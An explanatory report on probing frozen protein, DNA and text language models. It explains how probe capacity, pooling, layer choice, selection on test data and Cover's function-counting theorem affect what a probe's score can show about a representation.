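# Probing Frozen Sequence Models: How the Capacity of a Probe Affects What Can Be Concluded

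## What is a probe, and what can it mean for a representation to encode something?

Probing is a method for studying what a neural network's internal activity reveals about its input. A researcher runs data through a trained network, records the numbers it computes along the way, and trains a second, usually much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from those numbers. If the probe predicts well on data it has not seen, researchers commonly conclude that the network "encodes" the property. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2022) warns that the procedure is less simple than it looks. Much of the difficulty is that "encodes" can stand for several different claims.

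### Sequence models and their activations

This report concerns probes of pretrained sequence models. A language model for text learns by predicting missing or upcoming words across a very large body of text. Protein language models do the same with amino acids, the twenty or so building blocks that biologists write as letters, and DNA language models do it with nucleotides. Some of these models, such as the ESM-2 family for proteins, learn by filling in hidden letters from the context on both sides. Others, such as ProGen2, predict each letter from the ones to its left. Neither kind of training needs human labels.

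A model splits its input into tokens. In most protein models a token is one amino acid, though a few, such as ProtGPT2, merge neighbouring amino acids into longer tokens. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of layers repeatedly updates with information from other positions. The numbers a layer outputs are called its activations. The vectors at a given layer form the representation of the input. This representation has one vector per token, unless the researcher pools them into a single vector for the whole sequence, for instance by averaging.

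Researchers keep the model frozen during probing, meaning its weights do not change while the probe trains. They do this to study the model as pretraining left it. Fine-tuning, by contrast, continues to train the model's weights on a new task.

### Helix, strand or neither

The running example comes from proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes. Some stretches of the chain coil into helices, some lie extended as strands, and the rest do neither. Biologists call this local pattern secondary structure. The probe takes the model's vector at one position in the chain and predicts which of the three labels applies there.

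In *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026) tested ten protein language models on this task. Their labels came from DSSP, a program that assigns secondary structure to proteins of known shape. They fitted a linear classifier to the vectors of each layer and scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The smallest ESM-2 model, with 8 million parameters, reached 0.635 at its best layer, and the version with 650 million parameters reached 0.780.

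The same amino acid can sit in a helix in one protein and in a strand in another, so good prediction needs context. ESM-2 was pretrained only on sequences, without structure labels. The score of 0.780 may support the claim that the larger model encodes more about protein structure, depending on what else could have produced it.

### The definition

A probe is a function g that predicts a property of interest, z, from f(x), the representation of an input sequence x at a chosen layer of the frozen model f. The researcher fits g on labelled examples without changing f. The most common kind is the linear probe, which computes softmax(Wh + b) from a representation vector h. It takes weighted sums of the coordinates of h, adds a constant to each, and converts the results into probabilities, and training adjusts only W and b. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe adds one or more layers of nonlinear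 units between h and the output, so it can fit more complicated rules.

Belinkov writes the resulting score as a function of four things: the probe g, the model f, the dataset that trained the model, and the labelled dataset that trains and tests the probe. In the protein example, these are the linear classifier, ESM-2, the pretraining sequences, and the DSSP-labelled positions. Changing any of them can change the score. *Structure-Aligned Protein Language Model* (2025) also froze the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and predicted three secondary-structure types, but it used a head with a hidden size of 128, trained it for 20 epochs (passes through the data), and measured plain accuracy. Its result is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.780 of Joeres and colleagues, even though both concern the same frozen model and nominally the same property.

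### Where the method came from

*What's in an Embedding?* (Köhn, 2015) is one of the earliest probing studies. It examined word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that older language systems assigned to each word. Köhn trained linear classifiers to predict part of speech, case, tense and similar features from a single word's vector, in seven languages, and interpreted the results geometrically. A linear classifier of this kind divides the space into convex regions, one per class, so high accuracy means that the members of a class mostly lie together in one region. This interpretation doesn't cover how a larger system uses the vectors.

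The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio attached a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the sixteenth. Part of that fall may be due to the later probes having more inputs. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image, which left 256 inputs for the probe on the first block and 2,048 for the probe on the last.

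In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used probes to study how a network computes its answer as well as what a layer contains. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to work out nested sums such as "(ten minus (five plus three))". A network could store the result of each bracket on a stack or keep a running total. The two strategies imply different intermediate values at every step, so they trained linear "diagnostic classifiers" to predict each set of values from the network's hidden state. On expressions with nine numbers, predictions of the running total correlated with the true values at 0.95, while predictions of the stacked results correlated at only 0.52. They concluded that the network roughly follows the running-total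 strategy.

They chose a linear model so that the classifier would read information out of the hidden state without doing complex computation of its own. They also assumed that a high score indicates that the network computes the information, and that a low score suggests the information is absent. Their comparison of two rival hypotheses, which used the same kind of probe for both, is easier to defend than either assumption.

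### Four meanings of "encode"

Belinkov documents that, in the years that followed, researchers took good probe scores as signs of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, or of its role in the model's behaviour, often without defining the terms. "The representation encodes z" can mean four different things.

In the weakest sense, a representation encodes z if some function maps it to the right label, however complicated that function is and however long it takes to compute. A high probe score on a large enough set of unseen examples establishes this, but we learn little about the model from this, since the same may be true of the raw sequence.

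A more demanding claim is that z is accessible to a limited reader, which requires specifying the reader. *Conditional probing* (2021) does so by fixing a probe family in advance, meaning a set of functions from vectors to probabilities over labels, and measuring how well members of that family can perform. Alain and Bengio illustrate accessibility with a picture of a lion. A hex dump of the image file can contain more information than the picture a person sees, but only the picture would let someone recognize the lion in time to run. They also found that, on a standard set of handwritten digits, a linear probe made 8% errors on the first stages of a network and only 2% a few layers later. No layer can add information about the digit that was missing from its input, so the later layers must have put the existing information into a form that a linear probe could use. A high score shows access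 only for readers at least as capable as the probe that achieved it, so an MLP probe's success doesn't show whether a linear probe could do the same.

The third claim is that pretraining put the information into the representation, or at least made it accessible. A high probe score does not establish this. In the digit experiment, the network's weights were random, so the drop from 8% to 2% did not come from pretraining. Similarly, in proteins, some amino acids occur in helices more often than others, so a probe could beat guessing just by recovering the amino acid at each position, which any representation that keeps the sequence would allow. Pretraining can be credited for a high score only after a comparison shows that the same probe does worse without it.

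Finally, the sentence can mean that the model uses z, in the sense that its later computation depends on the information. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) gives three criteria for saying that a model represents a property. One of them is use, which requires that the information in the activations help the system perform some task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to tying the notion to a single task, arguing that a representation should help to explain behaviour across a range of tasks. A probe alone cannot show that a model meets either standard. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that activations can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. A high score does not establish use because the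 probe is a separate model, trained afterwards, that plays no part in producing the original model's output. To test for use, researchers have to intervene on the activations.

That a property is easy to read from a representation does not imply that the model uses it, nor does use imply that it is easy to read. A model might depend on a property that it stores in a form a linear probe cannot read, and pretraining might make a property easy to read even though the model does not use it.

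### The central problem

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ask whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure, "or has the probe just learned the task?" Their worry rests on a short argument. Suppose the representation is lossless, so that two different inputs never produce the same f(x). Then f has an inverse: from f(x) one can, in principle, work back to x. Now take any task t that the input determines, so that z = t(x). The function that first inverts f and then applies t,

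g*(h) = t(f⁻¹(h)),

returns the right label for every input, and it takes nothing but the representation as its argument. A probe with enough capacity (roughly, a large enough range of input-output rules that it can fit) can come as close to g* as one likes, and with enough labelled data training can find it. The argument never says what t is. It also never says what f learned. It applies equally to a superb protein model, to the same architecture with random weights, and to the raw sequence itself. At the limit, then, all lossless representations would earn the same score on every task, and the score would say nothing about the differences between them.

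Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved the lossless premise for left-to-right transformers, the architecture behind most text models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* shows that these models map different inputs to different final-token vectors with probability one, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of ordinary training steps. The researchers also looked for exceptions among 100,000 text prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. Their algorithm recovered 20-token prompts exactly from the per-token activations of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. They conclude that if a probe fails on such a model, "it is not because the information is missing".

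That conclusion shows that the input is recoverable, which does not make it accessible to a probe. Their algorithm runs candidate tokens through a copy of the model until one reproduces the observed vector, which no ordinary probe can do. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise says that there is a single correct answer but that computing it efficiently is hard. The theorem also guarantees only that vectors differ, and the difference may be very small. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a text model, the closest pair of vectors that Nikolaou and colleagues found was 0.001 apart.

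The theorem also does not cover biological models that read in both directions, such as ESM-2. In a left-to-right model, the vector at one position depends only on the letters up to that position, so it cannot reveal what comes after. It therefore lacks half of the neighbourhood that shapes a helix, and no probe, however strong, could recover that half. This probably explains some of the scores that Joeres and colleagues report for the left-to-right ProGen2 models. ProGen2 Medium scored 0.588 on the helix-strand task, below even the smallest ESM-2.

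"Enough data" is also a demanding condition. For an arbitrary task, g* might be a lookup table with an entry for every protein, and no training set would let a probe generalize to new ones. A probe is most likely to learn the task itself when the task has regularities that can be learned from a moderate number of examples, as secondary structure does. Suppose that a model's vector at some position only listed the amino acids nearby. A linear probe could add up the evidence from each neighbour separately. An MLP probe could also learn which combinations of neighbours tend to form a helix, and it might score well on unseen proteins. The probe would then have learned about protein structure from the DSSP labels, but researchers would attribute that knowledge to the language model. Barez and colleagues call such a property "computable from" the representation, which they distinguish from being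 encoded in it in any meaningful sense.

A weak probe avoids this danger, but it can miss a property that a slightly stronger probe would find. Barez and colleagues therefore list inferring a property's absence from a low score as an inappropriate use of probing. Researchers disagree about how to choose a probe. Hewitt and Liang prefer probes with high selectivity, meaning they do well on the real task and badly on one with random labels. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the best-performing probe regardless of its complexity, because they think probing should estimate how much information the representation contains.

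## How is a probe attached to a frozen model?

To attach a probe, a researcher chooses a layer of the frozen model and saves its activations for the labelled sequences. If each label describes a whole sequence, the researcher also pools that sequence's token vectors into one. The trainable part of the probe, called the head, then learns to predict the labels from these vectors. The researcher chooses the head's settings using validation data, which are labelled examples held out from training, and scores the final probe once on a separate test set. Several of these steps can make the probe more or less capable even if the head stays the same.

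### Choosing a layer

The 650-million-parameter ESM-2 has 33 layers, and each outputs a vector of 1,280 numbers for every residue (an amino acid in a protein chain). Many researchers use the last layer by default. Joeres and colleagues tested 186 pairings of a protein model with a task, and the last layer gave the best linear probe in only 21% of them. They think the last layers specialise in the pretraining task, which is to predict individual amino acids. In line with this, scores on per-residue tasks such as secondary structure rose with depth in most models, while scores on whole-protein tasks usually peaked earlier and then fell. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found a similar pattern in text models, where some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task.

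Other protein data favour late layers. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* (Vieira, Handojo and Wilke, 2025) probed all 30 layers of ESM C 300M on 40 deep mutational scans, which are experiments that measure the effects of many mutations in one protein. The last layer was most often the best, and the second-to-last was usually best otherwise. Joeres and colleagues, whose study also included ESM C 300M, found that early layers did best on mutational data. The two studies used different datasets and regression methods, and either difference could explain the disagreement. In practice, researchers have to find the best layer by trial, but they may not need all their labelled data to do so. With ESM-2 models, Joeres and colleagues needed only 15% of it to find a layer that scored at least 95% as well as the best one.

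### Extracting and scaling the activations

Since the frozen model never changes, a researcher can compute its activations once and reuse them for every probe. Storage is the main constraint. At four bytes per number, a pooled ESM-2 vector takes about 5 kilobytes, but storing a vector for each residue of a 300-residue protein takes 1.5 megabytes per layer, or 51 megabytes for all 33 layers. Joeres and colleagues used about 20 terabytes in total and left the largest models out of their per-residue tests for lack of space.

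Software can also corrupt the vectors. Vieira and colleagues found that on some Apple graphics chips, rounding errors accumulated until even the first significant digit of most coordinates was wrong. They found a different problem with AMPLIFY, a family of protein models. Software pads shorter sequences with extra tokens so that it can process several sequences at once, and in AMPLIFY this padding affected the vectors of the real residues. A protein's representation therefore depended on which other proteins were in its batch. Vieira and colleagues recommend checking a sample of vectors against ones computed on an ordinary processor, at full precision and one sequence at a time.

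The next step is to put the coordinates on a common scale. For each coordinate j, the researcher computes

z_j = (h_j − μ_j) / σ_j,

where μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of that coordinate over the training set. Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026), in *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*, a study of DNA language models, used no validation or test statistics at this step, so that nothing about the test examples could influence the probe. With whole-sequence labels, they pooled first and standardised the pooled vectors. Standardising does not change which rules a linear probe can express, because its weights can absorb the rescaling. It does change which rules training finds, since most probes carry a penalty on large weights, and a coordinate with a small spread needs a large weight to have any effect.

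Results from the text model Mamba-130M suggest that how a probe's inputs are scaled could matter a lot. The model carries a running state from one token to the next, and *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) used the final state as a summary of each sentence. These vectors pointed in almost the same direction whatever the sentence, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means an identical direction. An MLP probe trained to judge whether sentences were grammatical gave the same answer for all 1,043 validation sentences, and Wagh and Singh conclude that its input was effectively constant. But a probe on the same kind of vector reached 79% accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews, so the small differences between vectors did contain usable information. Wagh and Singh's probe first rescaled each vector using that vector's own mean and spread, which leaves the shared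 direction in place. Standardising each coordinate across the training set would have subtracted that direction and might have changed the result.

### One label per residue or one per protein

For secondary structure, each residue has its own label, so the head takes the vector h_i at position i without pooling. Other properties, such as where in the cell a protein works or the temperature at which it unfolds, belong to the whole protein. A few belong to pairs of residues. *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) probed for contacts, which it defines as pairs of residues within 8 angstroms of each other in the folded protein but at least six positions apart in the sequence.

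The choice affects how much data is available to train the head. The dataset that Joeres and colleagues used for secondary structure contains 15,176 proteins with an average length of 185 residues, which gives about 2.8 million per-residue labels but only 15,176 labels for any whole-protein property. Residues from the same protein are not independent examples, so researchers need to put them all in either the training set or the test set. The model can also limit the choice. For example, ProtGPT2 uses longer tokens, so it has no vector for a single residue.

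### Pooling

Let h_1, …, h_n be the token vectors of a sequence, without padding. Mean pooling averages them:

e = (1/n) Σ_i h_i.

The average of the residue vectors does not depend on their order and does not show what each residue contributed. If the vector of one residue in a 300-residue protein changes and the others stay the same, the average changes by only 1/300 as much. In practice the others usually change too, because the model computes each vector from its context. A linear head on a mean-pooled vector gives the average of the scores it would give the individual residues, so it suits properties that are themselves averages, such as the fraction of a protein that is helical.

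Max pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate at any position:

e_j = max_i h_ij.

A strong signal at a single site can remain after this, but the result no longer shows how many sites had the signal or where they were. The result e also mixes coordinates from different residues, so it may not resemble any vector the model computed.

Special-token pooling uses the vector of a marker that many models place at the start of the sequence, often called CLS:

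e = h_CLS.

Probing only the CLS token's vector discards every residue's own vector, so it depends on the model having collected a summary at that token. Pretraining may not train the model to do this. Vig and colleagues point out that language modelling does not explicitly use the CLS token.

Last-token pooling, e = h_n, is common for left-to-right models, in which only the final vector can depend on the whole sequence. It discards the earlier vectors, and the model also uses the final vector to predict the next token. In a model that reads in both directions, the vector at every residue can depend on the whole sequence, so the last one has no advantage.

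Learned-attention pooling computes a weighted average, with weights that come from a trainable vector q, called a query:

a_i = exp(q·h_i) / Σ_k exp(q·h_k),  e = Σ_i a_i h_i.

The probe can thus learn to focus on a binding site and ignore the rest of the chain. Pooling discards the order of the residues and most of the information in those with low weights. Pooling is now part of the probe, and because the weights depend on the vectors, the whole probe is nonlinear even when a linear classifier follows.

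Larger versions use several queries, or pass the vectors through a trainable matrix first. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025), a study of image models, shows that many of these added parameters are redundant. The standard design multiplies the input by a matrix before comparing it with each query. A single vector can replace each query and its matrix, and the probe can still produce the same attention weights. For 1,280-dimensional vectors and eight queries, this reduces the attention parameters from 1,639,680 to 10,240, so parameter count is an incomplete measure of capacity.

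Mean pooling is often hard to beat. Vieira and colleagues compared it with max pooling, the start token and several compression methods, using vectors from a 150-million-parameter ESM-2. The alternatives explained less of the variance than mean pooling did, by an average of 5 to 20 percentage points on mutational scans and by 20 to 80 points on a set of diverse proteins. Many of the properties in the second set, such as the frequency of an amino acid or the fraction of helix, are averages over the chain, which favours mean pooling. In *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), a project that trained a text model to produce embeddings, mean pooling also beat learned attention, even though learned attention has more trainable parameters.

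DNA models are less uniform. Across 18 tasks, Datta and colleagues got their best score with something other than mean pooling 13 times for HyenaDNA and 14 times for Nucleotide Transformer, but only twice for GENERATOR-v2. They chose the best rule for each task by test score, and some of these rules were practically tied with mean pooling, so the counts are better evidence that pooling matters than of which rule is best. Comparisons between models should therefore account for pooling. *Do Vision CIL Methods Transfer to Protein?* (2026) used mean pooling for ESM-2 but an attention-weighted mean for ProtBert, another protein model, so a difference between their scores could come from either the model or the pooling.

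### Comparing a mutant with its reference

To predict the effect of a mutation, a probe needs information about two sequences. Datta and colleagues ran the reference and the altered sequence through the frozen model separately, pooled each, and joined the results:

φ = [e_ref, e_alt, e_alt − e_ref, |e_alt − e_ref|].

With 1,280-dimensional vectors, φ has 5,120 coordinates. A linear head could compute the difference from the first two parts, but including it in φ lets a penalised head use it with smaller weights. No weighted sum of the other parts can reproduce the absolute difference, so a logistic regression on φ is linear in φ but not in the model's own vectors.

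In a deep mutational scan of one protein, every mutant has the same reference, so e_ref is constant. *Structure-Aware Masking for Protein Representation Learning* (2026) leaves it out and predicts the measured effect from the mutant's mean-pooled vector alone.

### Types of head

The weakest heads in common use are linear. For a numerical property, ridge regression chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

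Σ_i (y_i − w·h_i − b)² + α‖w‖²,

where a larger α forces smaller weights and so lowers the probe's capacity. *Structure-Aware Masking for Protein Representation Learning* tried nine values of α between 0.000001 and 100. For classes, logistic regression applies the softmax formula from the previous section, usually with the same kind of penalty. With 1,280 inputs and three classes, it has 1,280 × 3 weights and 3 constants, or 3,843 parameters.

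A low-rank head restricts a linear probe further by writing its weight matrix as a product of two thinner matrices, W = LR, so that all the scores depend on only a few directions in the representation. Hewitt and Liang used this to constrain a probe for 45 parts of speech. With only three classes (helix, strand and neither), only a rank of one restricts the probe, because softmax depends only on the differences between the three scores, and two directions are enough to determine those.

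A bilinear head scores a pair of tokens as h_iᵀAh_j, a weighted sum of all products between a coordinate of h_i and a coordinate of h_j. Hewitt and Liang used such a head to find the word that another word depends on grammatically, and the same form could score contacts between residues. For 1,280-dimensional vectors, a full matrix A has 1,638,400 parameters, and restricting it to rank 10 reduces this to 25,600.

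A support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel classifies a new vector by its similarity to stored training examples. The similarity of two vectors is K(h, h′) = exp(−γ‖h − h′‖²). When γ is large, only very close examples affect the result, and the boundary between classes can bend around individual points. This probe has no fixed number of parameters, since the number of examples it stores can grow with the training set. Joeres and colleagues used a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour probe. The nearest-neighbour probe compares each vector with its ten closest training examples, and it also has no fixed number of parameters.

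An MLP head with one hidden layer computes softmax(W₂ g(W₁h + b₁) + b₂), where g sets negative values to zero. With 10 hidden units, it has 12,843 parameters in the three-class example. Datta and colleagues used two hidden layers, of 512 and 256 units, which would give 787,971 parameters in the same example, about 205 times as many as the linear probe. Hewitt and Liang tried to limit their probes by shrinking the hidden layer, penalising large weights, training on fewer examples, stopping early, and using dropout, which switches off random units during training.

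All of these heads receive one vector or a pair. Hewitt and Liang note that researchers restrict the input in this way to keep probes simple. Attention heads and convolutional networks are not limited to one or two vectors and can combine information from the whole sequence. Even a linear head can do more with a window of nine neighbouring vectors, because it can combine them into a context that no single vector contains.

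Stärk, Dallago and colleagues (2021), in *Light attention predicts protein location from the language of life*, built an attention head to predict which of ten parts of the cell a protein works in. Its input is the full set of residue vectors from ProtT5, a frozen protein model with 1,024 dimensions. Two convolutions slide along the chain with a window of nine residues. At each position j, one computes 1,024 values v_ij and the other computes 1,024 scores e_ij. For each feature i, a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 over the length of the protein, and the head takes the weighted sum:

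α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_l exp(e_il),  x′_i = Σ_j α_ij v_ij.

It therefore has 1,024 separate attention patterns, while the simple formula above has one. The head joins x′ to the maximum of each value over the chain and passes both to a small feed-forward network that predicts the location.

This head has 19 million parameters, nearly all of them in the two convolutions. Stärk and colleagues trained it on 9,503 proteins, or about 2,000 parameters per protein. It reached 86.0% accuracy on the standard test set, compared with 82.0% for a stack of ordinary convolutions and 75.3% for an attention layer with a single learned query. The learned weighting contributed little, since accuracy fell only to 85.3% when they replaced the softmax with a plain average. The same head reached 43.5% with one-hot encodings in place of the ProtT5 vectors, so it could not have learned the task nearly as well from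 the raw letters and these training data. This comparison does not show how accurate a weaker probe would be on the ProtT5 vectors.

The table gives the number of parameters for several heads with 1,280-dimensional vectors and three classes.

| Head | Input | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, rank 1 | One vector | 1,286 |
| Linear | One vector | 3,843 |
| One attention query and a linear classifier | All token vectors | 5,123 |
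| MLP, 10 hidden units | One vector | 12,843 |
| Linear, window of nine | Nine neighbouring vectors | 34,563 |
| MLP, 512 and 256 hidden units | One vector | 787,971 |
| Light attention, convolutions only | All token vectors | About 23.6 million |

### Selecting settings without the test set

With 33 layers, five pooling rules and three heads, a researcher has 495 probes to choose from. The number can be larger, since *PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 pooling rules for text models. If the researcher tries them all and reports the best test score, they have used the test labels to choose the probe. The search acts as extra capacity that the probe's parameter count does not include.

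The effect can be large even when the choices make no real difference. Suppose all 495 probes have a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors on a test set of 1,000 proteins are independent. The best probe would be expected to score nearly 84% by luck alone. Real probes on the same model make many of the same errors, so the inflation is usually smaller. It grows with the number of attempts and shrinks with the size of the test set.

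Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, demonstrated the problem on random data. They generated datasets of 40 samples in two equal classes, with 6,000 features per sample that did not differ between the classes. They tuned an SVM on each dataset by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data, trains on the rest and averages the errors on the held-out parts. For 38% of the datasets, the best settings had an estimated error below 30%. On new data, the tuned classifiers did no better than chance.

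Their remedy is nested cross-validation. An inner loop chooses the settings, and an outer loop tests the whole procedure, including that choice, on data the inner loop never used. This removed most of the bias. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* reached the same conclusion and found that a separate test set also works, which is simpler when there is enough data. The researcher trains every candidate on the training set, picks the one with the best validation score, and runs only that one on the test set. Its validation score is still too high on average, but its test score is not, because the test labels were not used to choose it.

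Datta and colleagues tested both ways of reporting on HyenaDNA. They held out 10% of the training data, used it to choose among five pooling rules and two heads, and compared the resulting test scores with the best scores in their test grid. The scores were close on most of the seven tasks. The largest gap was in recognising enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity, where the score was 0.479 with selection on the held-out data and 0.524 with selection on the test set. But both methods picked the same pooling rule and head for that task, so the gap must have another cause, such as the smaller training set or variation between runs. With only ten candidates, selection on the test set seems to have done little harm here.

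The ESM-2 secondary-structure scores in the previous section also come from a search over layers. Joeres and colleagues used the same validation data to choose each model's best layer and to report its score, with 33 layers to choose from in the 650-million-parameter model and six in the smallest. This probably added very little to either score because there were so many labelled residues, but it could raise scores considerably on a dataset of a few hundred proteins.

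A whole field can overuse a test set in the same way. Stärk and colleagues suspected that this had happened with the standard location benchmark, so they collected 490 new proteins with little similarity to any in the existing data. Their own head's accuracy fell from 86.0% on the old test set to 65.2% on the new one. Part of the fall came from a different mix of locations, since resampling the new set to match the old mix raised the score to 69%. The new proteins may also be harder to classify.

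Selecting a probe on validation data keeps the selection from inflating the test score, but a probe chosen from 495 candidates is still more flexible than one fixed in advance. Researchers comparing two models, or a model with a baseline, therefore need to run the same search for both.

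## How much can a linear probe learn on its own?

Researchers such as Hupkes and colleagues choose linear probes because they expect these probes to learn little of the task themselves, but a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, when it has fewer labelled examples than weights. It has one weight per coordinate, so a probe on an ESM-2 vector has 1,280 weights.

### Cover's function-counting theorem

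There are 2^N ways to divide N points into two classes. A linear probe can reproduce a division only if a flat boundary separates the two classes. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the number of divisions that a flat boundary through the origin can produce in d dimensions:

C(N, d) = 2 Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} (N−1 choose k).

The formula requires the points to be in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. According to Cover and Efron's *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, Steiner proved the formula for two and three dimensions in 1826, and Schläfli later extended it to any number of dimensions.

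*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a one-page proof that adds one point at a time. Every separable division of the first N points extends to at least one separable division of N + 1 points. It extends to two if some separating boundary passes through the new point, because tilting that boundary slightly can put the point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(N, d−1) of the divisions extend to two. Hence C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and applying this repeatedly gives the sum.

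A probe's constant acts as the weight on an extra coordinate that always equals 1, so it adds one to d. The corners of a square have two coordinates each, so d is 3, and the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible divisions of the four corners. The two exceptions put one pair of diagonally opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class.

For ESM-2, d is 1,281. When N is at most d, the formula gives 2^N, so a linear probe can fit every binary labelling of up to 1,281 points. This is because each example gives one equation in the weights, and there are at least as many weights as equations. The same argument applies to three classes or a numerical property. At N = 2d, or 2,562 points, the probe can fit exactly half of all labellings. By Orhan's normal approximation, the share it can fit falls from more than 99.9% at 2,400 points to about 0.4% at 2,700.

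The same linear probe can be very flexible on a small dataset and quite rigid on a large one. Many biological datasets have only a few hundred labelled examples. If a laboratory sorts 300 proteins into two classes, there are about 2 × 10^90 possible labellings, and a linear probe on pooled ESM-2 vectors could fit any of them. The secondary-structure dataset of Joeres and colleagues has about 2.8 million labelled residues, so a linear probe has no realistic chance of fitting random labels on it.

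Real vectors may not be in general position. If two proteins have identical vectors but different labels, no probe can fit both. More often, the vectors vary very little in some directions. The theorem still applies in that case, but a penalty on large weights may keep the probe from fitting arbitrary labels.

### Fitting old labels and predicting new ones

With 300 proteins, perfect accuracy on the training set is not evidence about the representation, since random labels would give the same result. The training labels also don't determine how the probe should classify a new protein. Adding that protein makes 301 points, still well below 1,281, so a linear probe can fit all the training labels whichever class it assigns to the new protein.

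Which of these probes a researcher gets depends on the training procedure, and whether it predicts well depends on regularities in the data. Cover left both out of his analysis, though he noted that examples of one category may cluster and that training may tend to place the boundary midway between the categories. A 37steps essay on pattern recognition, *curse of dimensionality*, dismisses this kind of theory as almost useless in practice because it treats all labellings as equally likely. That is a good objection to using the theorem to predict test error, but it does not affect the conclusion about training accuracy, because the probe can fit every labelling of fewer than 1,281 points.

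Perfect training accuracy does not rule out good predictions on new data either. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses a 2017 experiment in which image-recognition networks fitted their training labels almost perfectly, whether the labels were real or random. Their error on new images was low when they were trained on real labels and high when they were trained on random ones.

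Linear probes also score higher with real labels than with shuffled ones. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained them on four text models to predict correctness in medical question answering. It measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. With real labels, the AUC was between 0.71 and 0.77. With shuffled training labels, it averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer for one model still reached 0.622, which shows how much choosing the best layer can inflate a score.

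Memorised labels help on test data only if the test items repeat or resemble the training items. Words recur in text, so a probe that has memorised an arbitrary label for "dog" will be right whenever "dog" appears in the test set. Even a linear probe can therefore score well above guessing on Hewitt and Liang's control task. Proteins with a common ancestor often have similar sequences and similar vectors, so a probe can label a new member of a family correctly without having learned anything that applies to other families. Researchers split protein data by sequence similarity for this reason.

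For small datasets, a permutation test shows how high a score could be by chance. *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026), a study of image models, had so few images that each probe trained on 36 and predicted the one left out. The study shuffled the labels 1,000 times, repeated the whole procedure each time, and counted how often the shuffled score matched or beat the real one. With proteins, this test would not detect a probe that only recognises families, because shuffling gives related proteins unrelated labels and the probe would still beat its shuffled versions.

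### Effective degrees of freedom

Cover's theorem treats a labelling as either possible or impossible to fit. With a penalty on large weights, a probe may fit a labelling partly, and effective degrees of freedom measure how closely it can follow the labels. In ridge regression, the predictions on the training set are ŷ = Hy, where y holds the training labels, X holds the training vectors, one per row, and

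H = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

Here λ is the strength of the penalty (α in the ridge formula of the previous section). The diagonal entry H_ii gives the change in the prediction for example i when its own label rises by one. Adding up these entries gives the effective degrees of freedom, which *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) writes as

df(λ) = Σ_j s_j² / (s_j² + λ).

The s_j are the singular values of X, which measure how widely the examples spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. A direction adds almost one degree of freedom when s_j² is much larger than λ, and almost none when it is much smaller. The table shows this calculation for four directions.

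| Singular value | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Effective degrees of freedom | 3.489 | 2.400 | 0.593 |

The probe has four weights in every column, but its effective degrees of freedom fall from about 3.5 to 0.6. *Implicit Regularization Paths of Weighted Neural Representations* (2024) points out that they can never exceed the smaller of the number of examples and the number of dimensions.

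This measure also applies to probes that have no fixed number of parameters. A probe that averages the labels of the k nearest training examples has n/k degrees of freedom, where n is the number of examples. With 300 proteins and k = 10, this nearest-neighbour probe has 30, while an unpenalised linear probe on ESM-2 vectors could have 300. With the same k and the 15,176 proteins in the dataset of Joeres and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour probe would have about 1,518 and the linear probe at most 1,281. The linear probe is therefore the more flexible of the two only on the smaller dataset.

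The formula is exact for ridge regression but only a guide for logistic regression. It also applies only to predictions on the training inputs. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) develops a version for new inputs. For ridge regression, the basic form of this version also falls steadily towards zero as the penalty grows.

### Penalty, rank and sample size

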